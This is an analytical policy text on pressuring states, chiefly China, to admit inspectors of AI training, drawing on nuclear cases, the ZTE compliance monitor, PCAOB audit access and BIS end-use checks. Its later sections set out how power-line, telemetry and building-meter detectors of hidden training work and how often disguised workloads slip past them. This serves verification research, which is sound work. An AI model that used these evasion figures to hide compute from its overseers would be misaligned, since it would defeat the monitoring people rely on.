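| | Demand | Cost | Assurance | Access obtained | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1975–93 | Join the NPT and open all nuclear sites | Fuel cut-off, arms embargo, economic sanctions | Weak, because relief also depended on ending apartheid | Full, but only after it had dismantled its bombs | Sanctions lifted, no punishment for the late confession |
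| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Disarm under inspection | Trade embargo, air strikes, threat of invasion | A written promise that American officials contradicted | Extensive until 1998, and again from November 2002 | Invasion in 2003 |
| Libya, 2003 | Give up nuclear and chemical programmes | Sanctions, implied threat of force | Fairly strong, after secret talks and shared intelligence | Broad, though some chemical weapons stayed hidden | Sanctions relief, then NATO intervention in 2011 |
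| Iran, 2015–26 | Limit enrichment and accept closer inspection | Oil and banking sanctions, later air strikes | Strong enough for a deal, but dependent on one president | Close monitoring at first, almost none by late 2026 | Sanctions again in 2018, strikes in 2025 and 2026 |

The two governments that received the most careful assurances, Libya and Iran, gave inspectors access, and the United States later attacked both. The American promises had real effects, but the attacks made relying on them look foolish. Other governments have watched this happen. Iran's decision to sign the nuclear deal in 2015, after the attack on Libya, shows that a bad precedent can be overcome, but by 2026 there were more such precedents.

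China would be in a stronger position than any of these targets. Pauly expects promises between equals to be easier to believe, because each side can punish the other for breaking them. China has less reason than Iran to fear that admitting inspectors would lead to an air strike, but about as much reason to doubt that sanctions relief would outlast the president who granted it.

### Making relief believable

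Chip controls on China have the same problem as the sanctions on South Africa. Washington uses them to slow China's military, preserve an American lead in AI and gain leverage over trade, so Beijing can't tell which concession would end them. Congress can also overrule a president's offer. If the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China becomes law, a president could not promise those chips in return for inspections without Congress. A believable offer would name particular chips, depend only on China accepting inspections, and have the support of Congress in advance.

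Pauly's point about shared knowledge applies to smuggled chips. A Chinese company that declared every chip it owned might be confessing to breaches of American export law, and the declaration could bring new sanctions, so the company would have good reason to leave out the smuggled ones. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline would remove much of that risk. It would also reward smugglers, but the IAEA made a similar bargain in practice when it accepted South Africa's uranium declaration without asking about bombs.

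The proposal for chips that must renew a licence before they can go online is a small example of the assurance dilemma. A supplier who could switch off a buyer's chips for expelling inspectors could also switch them off after the buyer had kept every promise. A buyer can rely more on an ordinary chip, because nobody can shut it off remotely.

Staged relief limits how much either side has to trust the other. Suppose full access would do the target 60 units of harm and full relief would bring it 100 units of benefit. If the target opens everything first and the coercer then withholds relief, the target loses 60. If they divide the exchange into six equal steps, the target risks only 10 before it finds out whether relief is coming. The first step might be a list of civilian data centres in return for a fixed number of chips, and later steps could cover visits and training logs. Staging works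 best for measures that either side can stop. A government can send inspectors home but can't take back what they learned, so the most revealing checks should come last.

A third party could hold the relief until the target complies, but this has failed at least once. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil money in exchange for five detained Americans, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use. Iran freed the prisoners in September. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel the next month, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. A guarantor is weak if it depends on the coercer for its security, as Qatar does. For chips, the guarantor would have to be a country able to refuse both Washington and Beijing, and few countries that could supply or host advanced chips can do that.

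Courts can protect a company from the regulator that inspects it, but not necessarily from everyone else. The US Federal Trade Commission might want the training logs that a developer shows to the European Commission, and so might authors suing over the use of their books. A law that barred inspectors from sharing what they learned, except about compliance with the rules they were checking, would reduce this risk far more easily than any promise between rival states.

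### Falling behind while complying

A state that stops training larger AI models can start again later, but its rival may have moved a long way ahead in the meantime. This is an important difference from all four nuclear cases. Iran, for example, could return to its programme after the agreement broke down. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a higher level than it had reached before 2015, and a bomb would have been worth roughly as much to it then as six years earlier.

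McGuire estimates that the United States leads by eight months and that capability doubles every four months, so the lead is now two doublings, or a factor of four. If China paused for a year while American companies continued, the lead would grow to twenty months, which is five doublings, or a factor of 32. China would resume from that position if Washington then broke its promise, and even a coercer that kept its word could not restore the lost year.

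The loss might not be permanent. Followers can learn from published research and copy the answers of stronger models, and progress at the frontier could slow. But if a lead in AI research speeds up further research, as supporters of sabotage threats expect, falling a year behind could be decisive. The target has to judge how lasting the loss would be before anyone knows.

The problem comes from limits on training. Letting outsiders count its chips would not by itself make a government fall behind. If the coercer accepts the same limit, the gap stays at about eight months, but the target could be sure of that only if it had its own inspectors in American data centres.

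### Restraint by the leading state

The leading state could try to convince others that it would not use its lead in AI to destroy them, instead of limiting its own AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The paper aims to make a rival less likely to attack before the United States obtains overwhelming AI, and does not discuss how to win consent to inspection. But the promise would also matter to a government deciding whether it could safely accept limits.

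The first of the two difficulties they identify is that power shifts. A state's promise is believable if the state would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but powerful AI could change both amounts. Suppose the United States would lose 50 points in reputation by breaking a promise not to coerce a rival, and would gain only 10 points today, so it keeps the promise. If AI later raises the gain to 500, the same loss of reputation no longer restrains it. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had the technology.

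The second difficulty is that governments change. A sincere president may have a less scrupulous successor, or may come to want more as more becomes possible. Iran's experience in 2018, when President Obama's successor withdrew from the nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions, gives some support to this worry.

Public promises are the most familiar way for a government to bind itself, since voters or other states can punish it for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. States normally hold one another to their promises because they deal with each other repeatedly, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer need the others' cooperation.

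Their stronger alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it later wanted to. They consider measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware to prevent AI from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers and secret programmes. Their more speculative ideas include escrow and automatic degradation.

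Many of these promises would also need verification. Chinese officials could read a published rule about sovereignty, but they could not tell whether a secret military model followed it without examining the model. American agencies would object to that for the same reasons Chinese agencies object to American inspectors. The promise would also have to cover companies, which build most of the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power, so Beijing may not accept that a private laboratory is outside Washington's control.

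Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the rival is uncertain about the danger. Suppose China's leaders think there is an even chance that overwhelming AI is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it first if so, and an even chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is one in eight. Measures that halved the last of these chances would reduce the risk to one in sixteen, which might change a decision even though the promise of restraint remained far from certain.

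Patell and Guest think that if the rival is sure America will obtain such power alone, credibility would take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy effort. A limit on both countries would avoid much of that difficulty, because neither would have to trust the other with overwhelming power. But America would have to stop extending the lead that gives it leverage.

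## When market pressure has opened firms to outside inspectors

In the four nuclear cases the targets were governments, and the threats included air strikes and invasion. The United States has also pressed for access to Chinese companies by threatening only to cut them off from parts or investors, and since 2018 it has largely succeeded three times. These disputes are probably the closest precedents for using chips or markets to get inspectors into a Chinese AI laboratory, because they involve the same two governments and, in two of the three, BIS, the agency that now controls chip exports.

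### ZTE and the ban on American parts

ZTE, a Shenzhen company that makes phones and network equipment, admitted in March 2017 to 380 violations of American export rules, including a conspiracy to supply Iran with networks built from American equipment. Early in 2016 it had formed a team of employees to destroy or clean up records of its Iranian business, so that even the lawyers and accountants it had hired would not find them. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of one million yuan, about $150,000.

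ZTE settled for combined penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS suspended $300 million of that and a seven-year ban on ZTE's dealings in American goods and technology, on condition that the company tell the truth and break no more rules.

The suspended ban failed as a deterrent. ZTE had told the American government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), ZTE did not send the promised letters of reprimand until about a month after BIS asked for a status report in February 2018. All but one of these employees had received their bonuses.

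ZTE asked in its defence why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had behaved illogically throughout the investigation, and reasoned that if $892 million in penalties had not made the company honest, another $300 million was unlikely to. BIS activated the ban on 15 April.

ZTE's failure to comply needs explaining, because the threat was about as large as a company can face and the demand was trivial. Perhaps its managers thought nobody would ask for proof. They may also have cared more about their colleagues' bonuses than about a risk that fell mostly on shareholders. Either could happen at an AI developer, where the people who know what a training run involved are not necessarily the people who would bear the consequences of concealing it.

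American firms supplied perhaps a quarter of the components in ZTE's equipment, and its phones used Google's Android software. On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

### The deal that ended the ban

The ban was due to last seven years, and BIS had not told ZTE how to end it sooner. It was therefore closer to denial than to coercion until 13 May. That day, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and said he had instructed the Commerce Department to arrange it. The next day he linked this to the trade deal the two countries were negotiating. ZTE signed new terms on 7 June, less than eight weeks after the ban began.

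The company yielded quickly because it could not replace the American parts before it ran out of customers. Investors had valued it at roughly $20 billion before the ban. If its managers saw a 90 percent chance of losing all of that by refusing the terms and a 10 percent chance by accepting them, accepting was worth an expected $16 billion to them, more than eleven times the $1.4 billion in new penalties. With a margin that wide, a much weaker threat might also have worked, so the case is weak evidence of how much pressure a company needs before it will admit a monitor.

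Trump's intervention gave the company a way out, which the April order had not. It also showed other Chinese companies that a president may overrule an export agency if their own government asks him to, so they have less reason to fear the next ban.

The promise of relief was also uncertain. On 18 June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, and negotiators removed that provision only in July. ZTE still paid its $1 billion in June. This fits Pauly's view that a target facing severe harm will gamble on a doubtful assurance.

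### A monitor the company cannot dismiss

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) required ZTE to put a further $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. ZTE also had to replace its entire board within 30 days and remove its senior leadership. A new ten-year ban would stay suspended for as long as the company complied, and ZTE gave up any administrative appeal if BIS activated the ban.

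For the same ten years, ZTE must retain a "special compliance coordinator" whom BIS selects. The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's leadership and to BIS, and was expected to need at least six staff, all at ZTE's expense. He has full access to the people, records, systems, facilities and technical information that bear on export compliance. If ZTE objects to one of his actions and the two cannot agree, BIS decides. ZTE may not hire him until five years after the order ends, so he has less reason to please the company.

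Commerce lifted the ban in July 2018, after ZTE made the escrow deposit (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion*, 2018). In August it named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as coordinator. This arrangement goes well beyond anything Anthropic or OpenAI promised when they offered to embed evaluators, because ZTE can neither choose the coordinator nor remove him.

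ZTE may still withhold documents that Chinese law protects as state secrets, but it must tell BIS how many there are, describe each one and confirm that it has asked Beijing to release them. Although BIS could all but close the company, ZTE handed over its contracts, invoices and emails during the original investigation only after the Chinese government did not object.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the coordinator has found or prevented, because the agreement requires regular reports to BIS and ZTE but not to the public. BIS does not appear to have activated the suspended ban since 2018. This may be because ZTE obeyed the rules, because the coordinator missed violations, or because BIS was reluctant to reopen the dispute during later trade talks.

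A little more is public about a second monitor, whom a federal court in Texas appointed under ZTE's 2017 guilty plea. In October 2018 the judge extended that monitor's term to 2022 because of the false statements about discipline. In March 2022 he found that ZTE had violated its probation again, over a visa fraud scheme involving a former research director, but he let the probation end. Neither monitor's main job was to look for visa fraud, so this is weak evidence that monitoring failed. It does suggest that a firm can still engage in many other kinds of misconduct under a monitor with a narrow remit.

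### Audit papers and the threat of delisting

Companies that sell shares to the American public must use auditors whose work the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can inspect. Congress created the board in 2002 after several accounting scandals. The board reviews audits rather than conducting its own. Its inspectors pick a sample and read the auditors' working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditors' opinions.

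China would not let them do this. As The Accountant explains, Chinese law requires companies to keep records of their business in China within the country, and secrecy laws restrict what foreigners may see. Chinese officials said access was possible only under a cooperative agreement. But the PCAOB found in 2021 that they had persistently taken positions that prevented such agreements from being finalised or fully carried out. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York.

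The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, according to the National Law Review, set a deadline for resolving the dispute. The board would decide whether a foreign government was blocking its inspections. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, companies that used the affected auditors would first have to make extra disclosures in their annual reports. After three consecutive years without access, the SEC would ban trading in their shares.

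The count began with 2021, so the first bans could not come before 2024. But Chinese shares in New York fell sharply as early as March 2022, when the SEC named the first five companies under the Act. Within a week, the Chinese government announced that talks with American regulators were making progress. In April, the Chinese securities regulator proposed dropping a requirement that Chinese officials lead on-site inspections.

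The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the burden of staying listed, but leaving also spared them future inspections. About 200 companies still faced delisting when inspectors reached Hong Kong in September, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

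### Three tests of access

When the PCAOB (2022) announced the August agreement, it called it only a first step and said it would have to test the agreement before its December decision. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes the three tests.

First, the board had to choose which audit firms, audits and potential violations it examined, without consulting Chinese officials. It chose KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and inspected eight of their audits. Staff deliberately included types of audits that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. They began with five audits and added three as they learned about the firms' other work, including one audit added because of something a firm disclosed on the first day.

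The second requirement was that inspectors could see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep whatever they needed. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading thousands of pages. They asked for documents to be transferred in two batches, halfway through and at the end, and Chinese officials met both deadlines.

Inspectors also needed to interview anyone who had worked on the audits. They gave the Chinese securities regulator a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the agreement, and finished taking testimony on schedule in November.

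These are good tests because they measure what the inspectors could do in practice, not just what the agreement promised. The board also chose cases likely to provoke a refusal. Anyone negotiating access to AI training could use the same method. They would choose the data centre, ask for complete logs, interview the engineers, and put little trust in a signed agreement until all of this had happened.

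On 15 December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. Its chair, Erica Williams, said this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB, 2022). The timing supports her, though she had reason to thank Congress, which had given her agency the power. It took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress" to get this far, according to the *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), but the agreement came only 20 months after the Act became law.

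Congress then cut the waiting period from three years to two. According to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*, its chair welcomed the change on 23 December, about a week after the announcement. The amendment raised only the penalty for a future refusal, so China had no more to fear than before as long as it kept providing access, though it might still have resented the change.

### What the inspectors found, and access in 2026

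Seven of the eight audits had rates of deficiencies that the board considered unacceptable, reports Aaron Nicodemus, editor of the trade publication Compliance Week. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support important parts of their opinions, which does not mean that the seven companies' accounts were false. The board had said that it often finds such problems when it first inspects firms in a country.

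In November 2023 the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over work that included audits of Luckin Coffee, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). China did not end the arrangement over either penalty. This is encouraging, because a target might tolerate inspectors only until they find violations.

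By 2026 American officials were less sure that the access was still complete. In February Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told senators that the board's new members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). They would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). The Office of Senator Rick Scott complained in a letter that regulators had never addressed earlier concerns and that Chinese companies still benefited from American investors' money.

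Inspections were nevertheless continuing in October. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the Chinese securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the American side insisted it would not lower its inspection standards there. Access has become somewhat more direct since 2022, when papers and witnesses had to be brought to Hong Kong. It has lasted four years, which is respectable for an arrangement between rivals and longer than Pauly's looser definition of success would require.

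### Deadlines for end-use checks

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers abroad to check that buyers of sensitive American goods keep them where they are supposed to be and use them as promised. In China, these end-use checks take place under an understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries, and Chinese officials must arrange each visit. They often delayed visits, partly because of the pandemic, while the goods continued to arrive.

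On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first broad controls on AI chips and set deadlines for foreign governments to allow its checks on companies. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS asked for it, BIS would start adding the company to its Unverified List. American exporters have to do extra paperwork to supply companies on that list and can't use some licence exemptions. After another 60 days of obstruction, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut off most American supplies. BIS also put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List on 7 October.

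The Chinese commerce ministry began arranging more checks. In mid-December, a little over two months later, BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks on them. It removed another 27 in August 2023, days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing.

Some cooperation had started before the new deadlines. In February 2022, BIS put two subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer, on the Unverified List, and the company's shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. The listing gave the company a reason to lobby for a visit. American officials later visited its plant in Wuxi, and BIS removed that subsidiary from the list on the day it announced the deadlines. The deadlines seem to have made the Chinese government's cooperation more regular.

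Russia faced the same timetable but did not allow the checks, so in December BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. The threat had little force there because sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already stopped most American technology exports to Russia, and the Russian government had no good relationship with Washington to protect.

Passing a check also did not guarantee that a firm would avoid further restrictions. Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker, was among the 31 organisations listed in October. In December BIS put it on the Entity List for a different stated reason, the risk that it would supply other restricted Chinese companies. A chipmaker in its position could reasonably doubt that a successful visit would have kept it off the Entity List.

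ZTE's settlement had already gone further than this policy. For transactions after 2 March 2017, it requires ZTE to accept end-use checks in China outside the understanding between the American and Chinese commerce ministries. ZTE was facing ruin, and it agreed to terms that the Chinese government had not granted American officials for companies in general.

### Conditions behind the access

| | ZTE | Audit inspections | End-use checks |
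|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A monitor for compliance with US export law | Working papers and staff of auditors | A visit to see particular goods |
| Penalty | Ban on American goods, already in force | Trading ban after three years | Two listings, each after 60 days |
| Way out | None at first, then a negotiated settlement | Access that passed three tests | A completed check |
| What the target needed | Chips, parts and software | American investors | American equipment and parts |
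| Beijing's part | Did not object to handing over documents | Signed terms and arranged access | Arranged visits |

In all three disputes, the demand was narrow, the companies depended on something American, and they eventually had a clear way to resolve the dispute. The inspectors wanted information about accounts or exports, which Beijing could give up without changing any policy it cared about deeply. The other conditions fit less well.

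Only the audit law's penalty was nearly automatic. Once the board had found three years of obstruction, the SEC had to impose a ban, and the president could not bargain it away as he did ZTE's. This made the threat more believable. The promise of relief was also more believable, because a finding of access restarted the three-year count. The end-use policy set dates, but officials still had to decide on each listing. ZTE had no deadline and yielded fastest, so a dated penalty is evidently unnecessary when the target is losing business every day.

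The deadlines probably mattered most where the penalty had not yet taken effect. When there was no deadline, Chinese regulators let the audit dispute run for more than 15 years because they faced no penalty for delay. An AI inspection law without a deadline could lead to similarly long negotiations.

Three successes can't show that these conditions are sufficient, because I chose cases in which inspectors got in. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company larger than ZTE, has been on the Entity List since May 2019 with no published terms for getting off. It survived by finding and making substitutes, and it admitted no American monitor. Unlike ZTE, Huawei had no offer to accept and had better alternatives, so we can't tell from its case which difference mattered more.

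China's government was also involved every time. In none of these disputes did inspectors get into a company over Beijing's objections. The penalties fell on companies, but they worked by putting pressure on a government that wanted its companies to keep their American suppliers and investors. These cases are better described as coercion of a state through its firms than as coercion of firms alone.

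### Why AI training would be harder to open

Training records are more sensitive than an auditor's working papers, which can embarrass a company and perhaps reveal some of its customers. Training records could show a rival how to build a better model, and some of the chips used in training may also serve the Chinese military. Beijing also had something to gain from opening audit papers, because doing so helped Chinese companies raise money. If it opened a leading AI laboratory to inspectors, China could lose its rank in a technology that both governments treat as a contest.

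The state secrets exemption would therefore matter much more in an AI laboratory than it did at ZTE, where it was tolerable because BIS mostly wanted invoices, shipping records and emails. Beijing could apply it to the training data, the code and the location of the chips, leaving inspectors with little to inspect. A coercer could refuse the exemption, but it would then be asking for something China did not grant in the ZTE settlement.

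Beijing could also withdraw its most sensitive developers from the market they are threatened with losing, as the state-owned companies withdrew from New York. Alibaba and Baidu train large models and are listed in the United States, so Congress could in principle make access to training records a condition of listing. But both companies are also listed in Hong Kong. DeepSeek is privately owned, so a delisting threat would not affect it.

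Chinese companies may now face penalties for cooperating. The United States warned in November 2026 that China had made new rules against cooperating with "improper" foreign laws, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). In May, China had urged companies and individuals not to cooperate with a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

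Suppose a Chinese developer would lose 50 if the United States cut off its chips, and 20 by admitting inspectors. If refusal makes the cut-off certain and acceptance prevents it, the developer accepts. But if the Chinese government would fine it 40 for accepting, it would lose 60 by accepting, so it refuses. The United States would then have to threaten a loss of more than 60, and the Chinese government could respond by raising the fine. The developer's home government will usually prevail, because it can close the company or arrest its managers.

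Washington's threats may also be losing force. ZTE's dependence on American parts was a warning to the whole Chinese technology industry, and Chinese officials have since told companies to avoid some Nvidia chips and buy domestic ones. In 2018 and 2022 Beijing was trying to preserve its companies' access to American suppliers and investors. If it now wants them to do without American chips, a threat to withhold those chips would give it less reason to accept inspections than the earlier threats did.

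Chinese technology companies also seem less willing to receive American officials when refusing carries no penalty. In July 2026 a delegation from a commission that advises Congress on China visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies. 王 (2026), in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, published by the state-run China Economic Net, points out that the commission had recently urged tighter export controls. Companies have little reason to host people who may use the visit to argue for restricting them, so this is only weak evidence of how they would treat inspectors with legal powers.

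Of these precedents, end-use checks transfer best to AI. They already apply to American hardware in China, and counting the chips in a commercial data centre is a modest extension of checking that a machine tool is in a factory. A rule could require operators to admit inspectors within 60 days of a request, and deny new chips and technical support to any that missed the deadline until they complied. China might accept this for civilian sites that still depend on American equipment, as it accepted checks on other goods. But counting chips does not show what they have trained, and asking for logs and code as well would make the demand broader.

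## Whether refusal and cheating can be seen in time

If a government refuses to admit inspectors, the coercer knows the same day. Cheating is harder to detect. A government can admit inspectors to every data centre it has declared while training a forbidden model in an undeclared building, or it can train the model in a declared data centre and misreport the work.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a government that won't cooperate is breaking the rules. An agreement can also make refusal itself an offence, so the coercer doesn't have to prove what is inside a building that inspectors can't enter. If the government stalls, a deadline can make the delay count as refusal, as in the American policy on end-use checks.

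Coercion also gives the target more reason to cheat. A government that wanted the agreement stands to lose its rival's restraint if inspectors catch it cheating, on top of any punishment. A government that signed under threat may care little about that restraint, so only the punishment deters it. Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013 both accepted inspection under pressure and hid part of their weapons programs.

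As with threats of sabotage, weak detection lowers p, here the chance that a government is punished if it cheats, and false alarms raise q, the chance that it is punished even if it complies. Suppose a government would lose 40 by complying, nothing by cheating undetected, and 100 if punished. The coercer catches 70 percent of cheats, wrongly accuses 10 percent of honest governments, and punishes 90 percent of those it accuses. Then p is 0.63 and q is 0.09, so the government complies, because complying reduces its expected loss from punishment by 54, more than the 40 it loses by complying.

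If the coercer catches only 50 percent of cheats, honesty reduces the government's expected punishment by only 36, so it cheats. It also cheats if the coercer still catches 70 percent but wrongly accuses 30 percent of honest governments, because the reduction is again 36. A coercer that accepts weaker evidence to catch more cheats can therefore cause more cheating.

### What outsiders can see without consent

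Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

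This limit comes from a single open-source study, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study looked at sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 chips or more but would find it difficult to hide 100,000.

Electricity records can help detect hidden AI chips, because 10,000 chips draw about 10 megawatts day and night. Some smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar power, so the records alone may not be enough to identify a data center. The coercer would also need to get the records from the local utility, and a hostile government could forbid the utility to share them.

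Another approach is to trace the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, but it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred projects of 10,000 chips each.

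Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. They think searching might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could track new chips from the start. The millions already sold are harder to track, and a coercer would have to rely largely on the target's own declaration of them.

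Spies, intercepted messages and bank records can fill some of the gaps, as the informant in Taiwan's nuclear programme did. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes such methods as useful for catching incomplete declarations but unlikely to give one state reliable, continuing knowledge of everything a rival's data centres compute.

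### What inspectors and insiders add

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection is technically possible today and that governments could set up a register of owners and locations in under a year. Secure location reporting by the chips themselves is at least two years away. A separate security processor fitted beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another to manufacture and install. Most of the other methods they review need years of research.

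Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about the present. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute if an agreement started today, but could after five years of serious effort. Simple equipment outside the chip might take only months to build. Their full scheme also needs a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard, where software could test a suspect's records without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

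The two reports disagree less than it seems, because they start from different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and accept intrusive visits as a substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will insist on keeping military and commercial secrets, that developers can spread training over many small sites, and that algorithms will improve quickly. The second set of assumptions probably fits a coerced government better. So for the next few years, a coercer could verify the location of a target's declared chips much more confidently than their use.

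Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work), and states could start these with little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these three until engineers solve a list of open problems.

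*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards may work less well in a coerced country, where the government can portray an informant as a traitor working for the state that threatened the country.

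Interviews have a similar weakness. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but that government would then hear everything its researchers said. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, Iraqi scientists at first refused to speak to them without an official present.

### Sensors tested in 2026

Engineers have begun to test whether sensors can detect training without reading code or data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training from the use of a finished model, and from non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy.

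Four ways of disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The software still caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time with a further test. The results come from a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probe.

A cheaper method uses the readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports identifying training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine kinds of chip, but with only 43 to 87 percent accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads. The owner controls the software that the readings pass through, so the method needs tamper-proof reporting before anyone could use it against a hostile operator.

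It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. Suppose the same rate applied to whole sites, and inspectors checked 1,000 sites, ten of them cheating. If they caught all ten, they would also accuse about 30 honest sites, so about three in four accusations would be wrong.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that uses one power meter for the whole building. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm.

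If each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest site checked every five minutes would set off about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over time and raise an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely at an honest site. Their method produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. The best of eight kinds of disguise went undetected for a whole day in 13 percent of runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 percent more computing.

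Nearly doubling the cost of cheating would deter a company with a tight budget but might not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long, because the states they have in mind could spend billions of dollars on evasion.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. They also warn that other repetitive work, including some ordinary use of finished models, could set off the alarm. Training below the permitted limit could also set it off, since the meter cannot reliably measure the size of a run. An alarm would therefore be a reason to look at the records, but by itself only weak evidence of a violation.

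*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to detect falsification of those records. A device on the cables into a data centre would compute short codes from all the data passing through and send only those codes to the inspectors. The inspectors could later pick codes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for testing in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

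Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would cover only declared sites under physical guard. All the sensors in this group have this limit or at least need the owner's cooperation. They could help keep a target honest after it had let inspectors in, but they would not reveal a secret site before then.

### A run of 29 days or 290

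The time available to a coercer depends mostly on how many chips the target uses. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's advertised peak, and never stops. The length of a run in days is then:

total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

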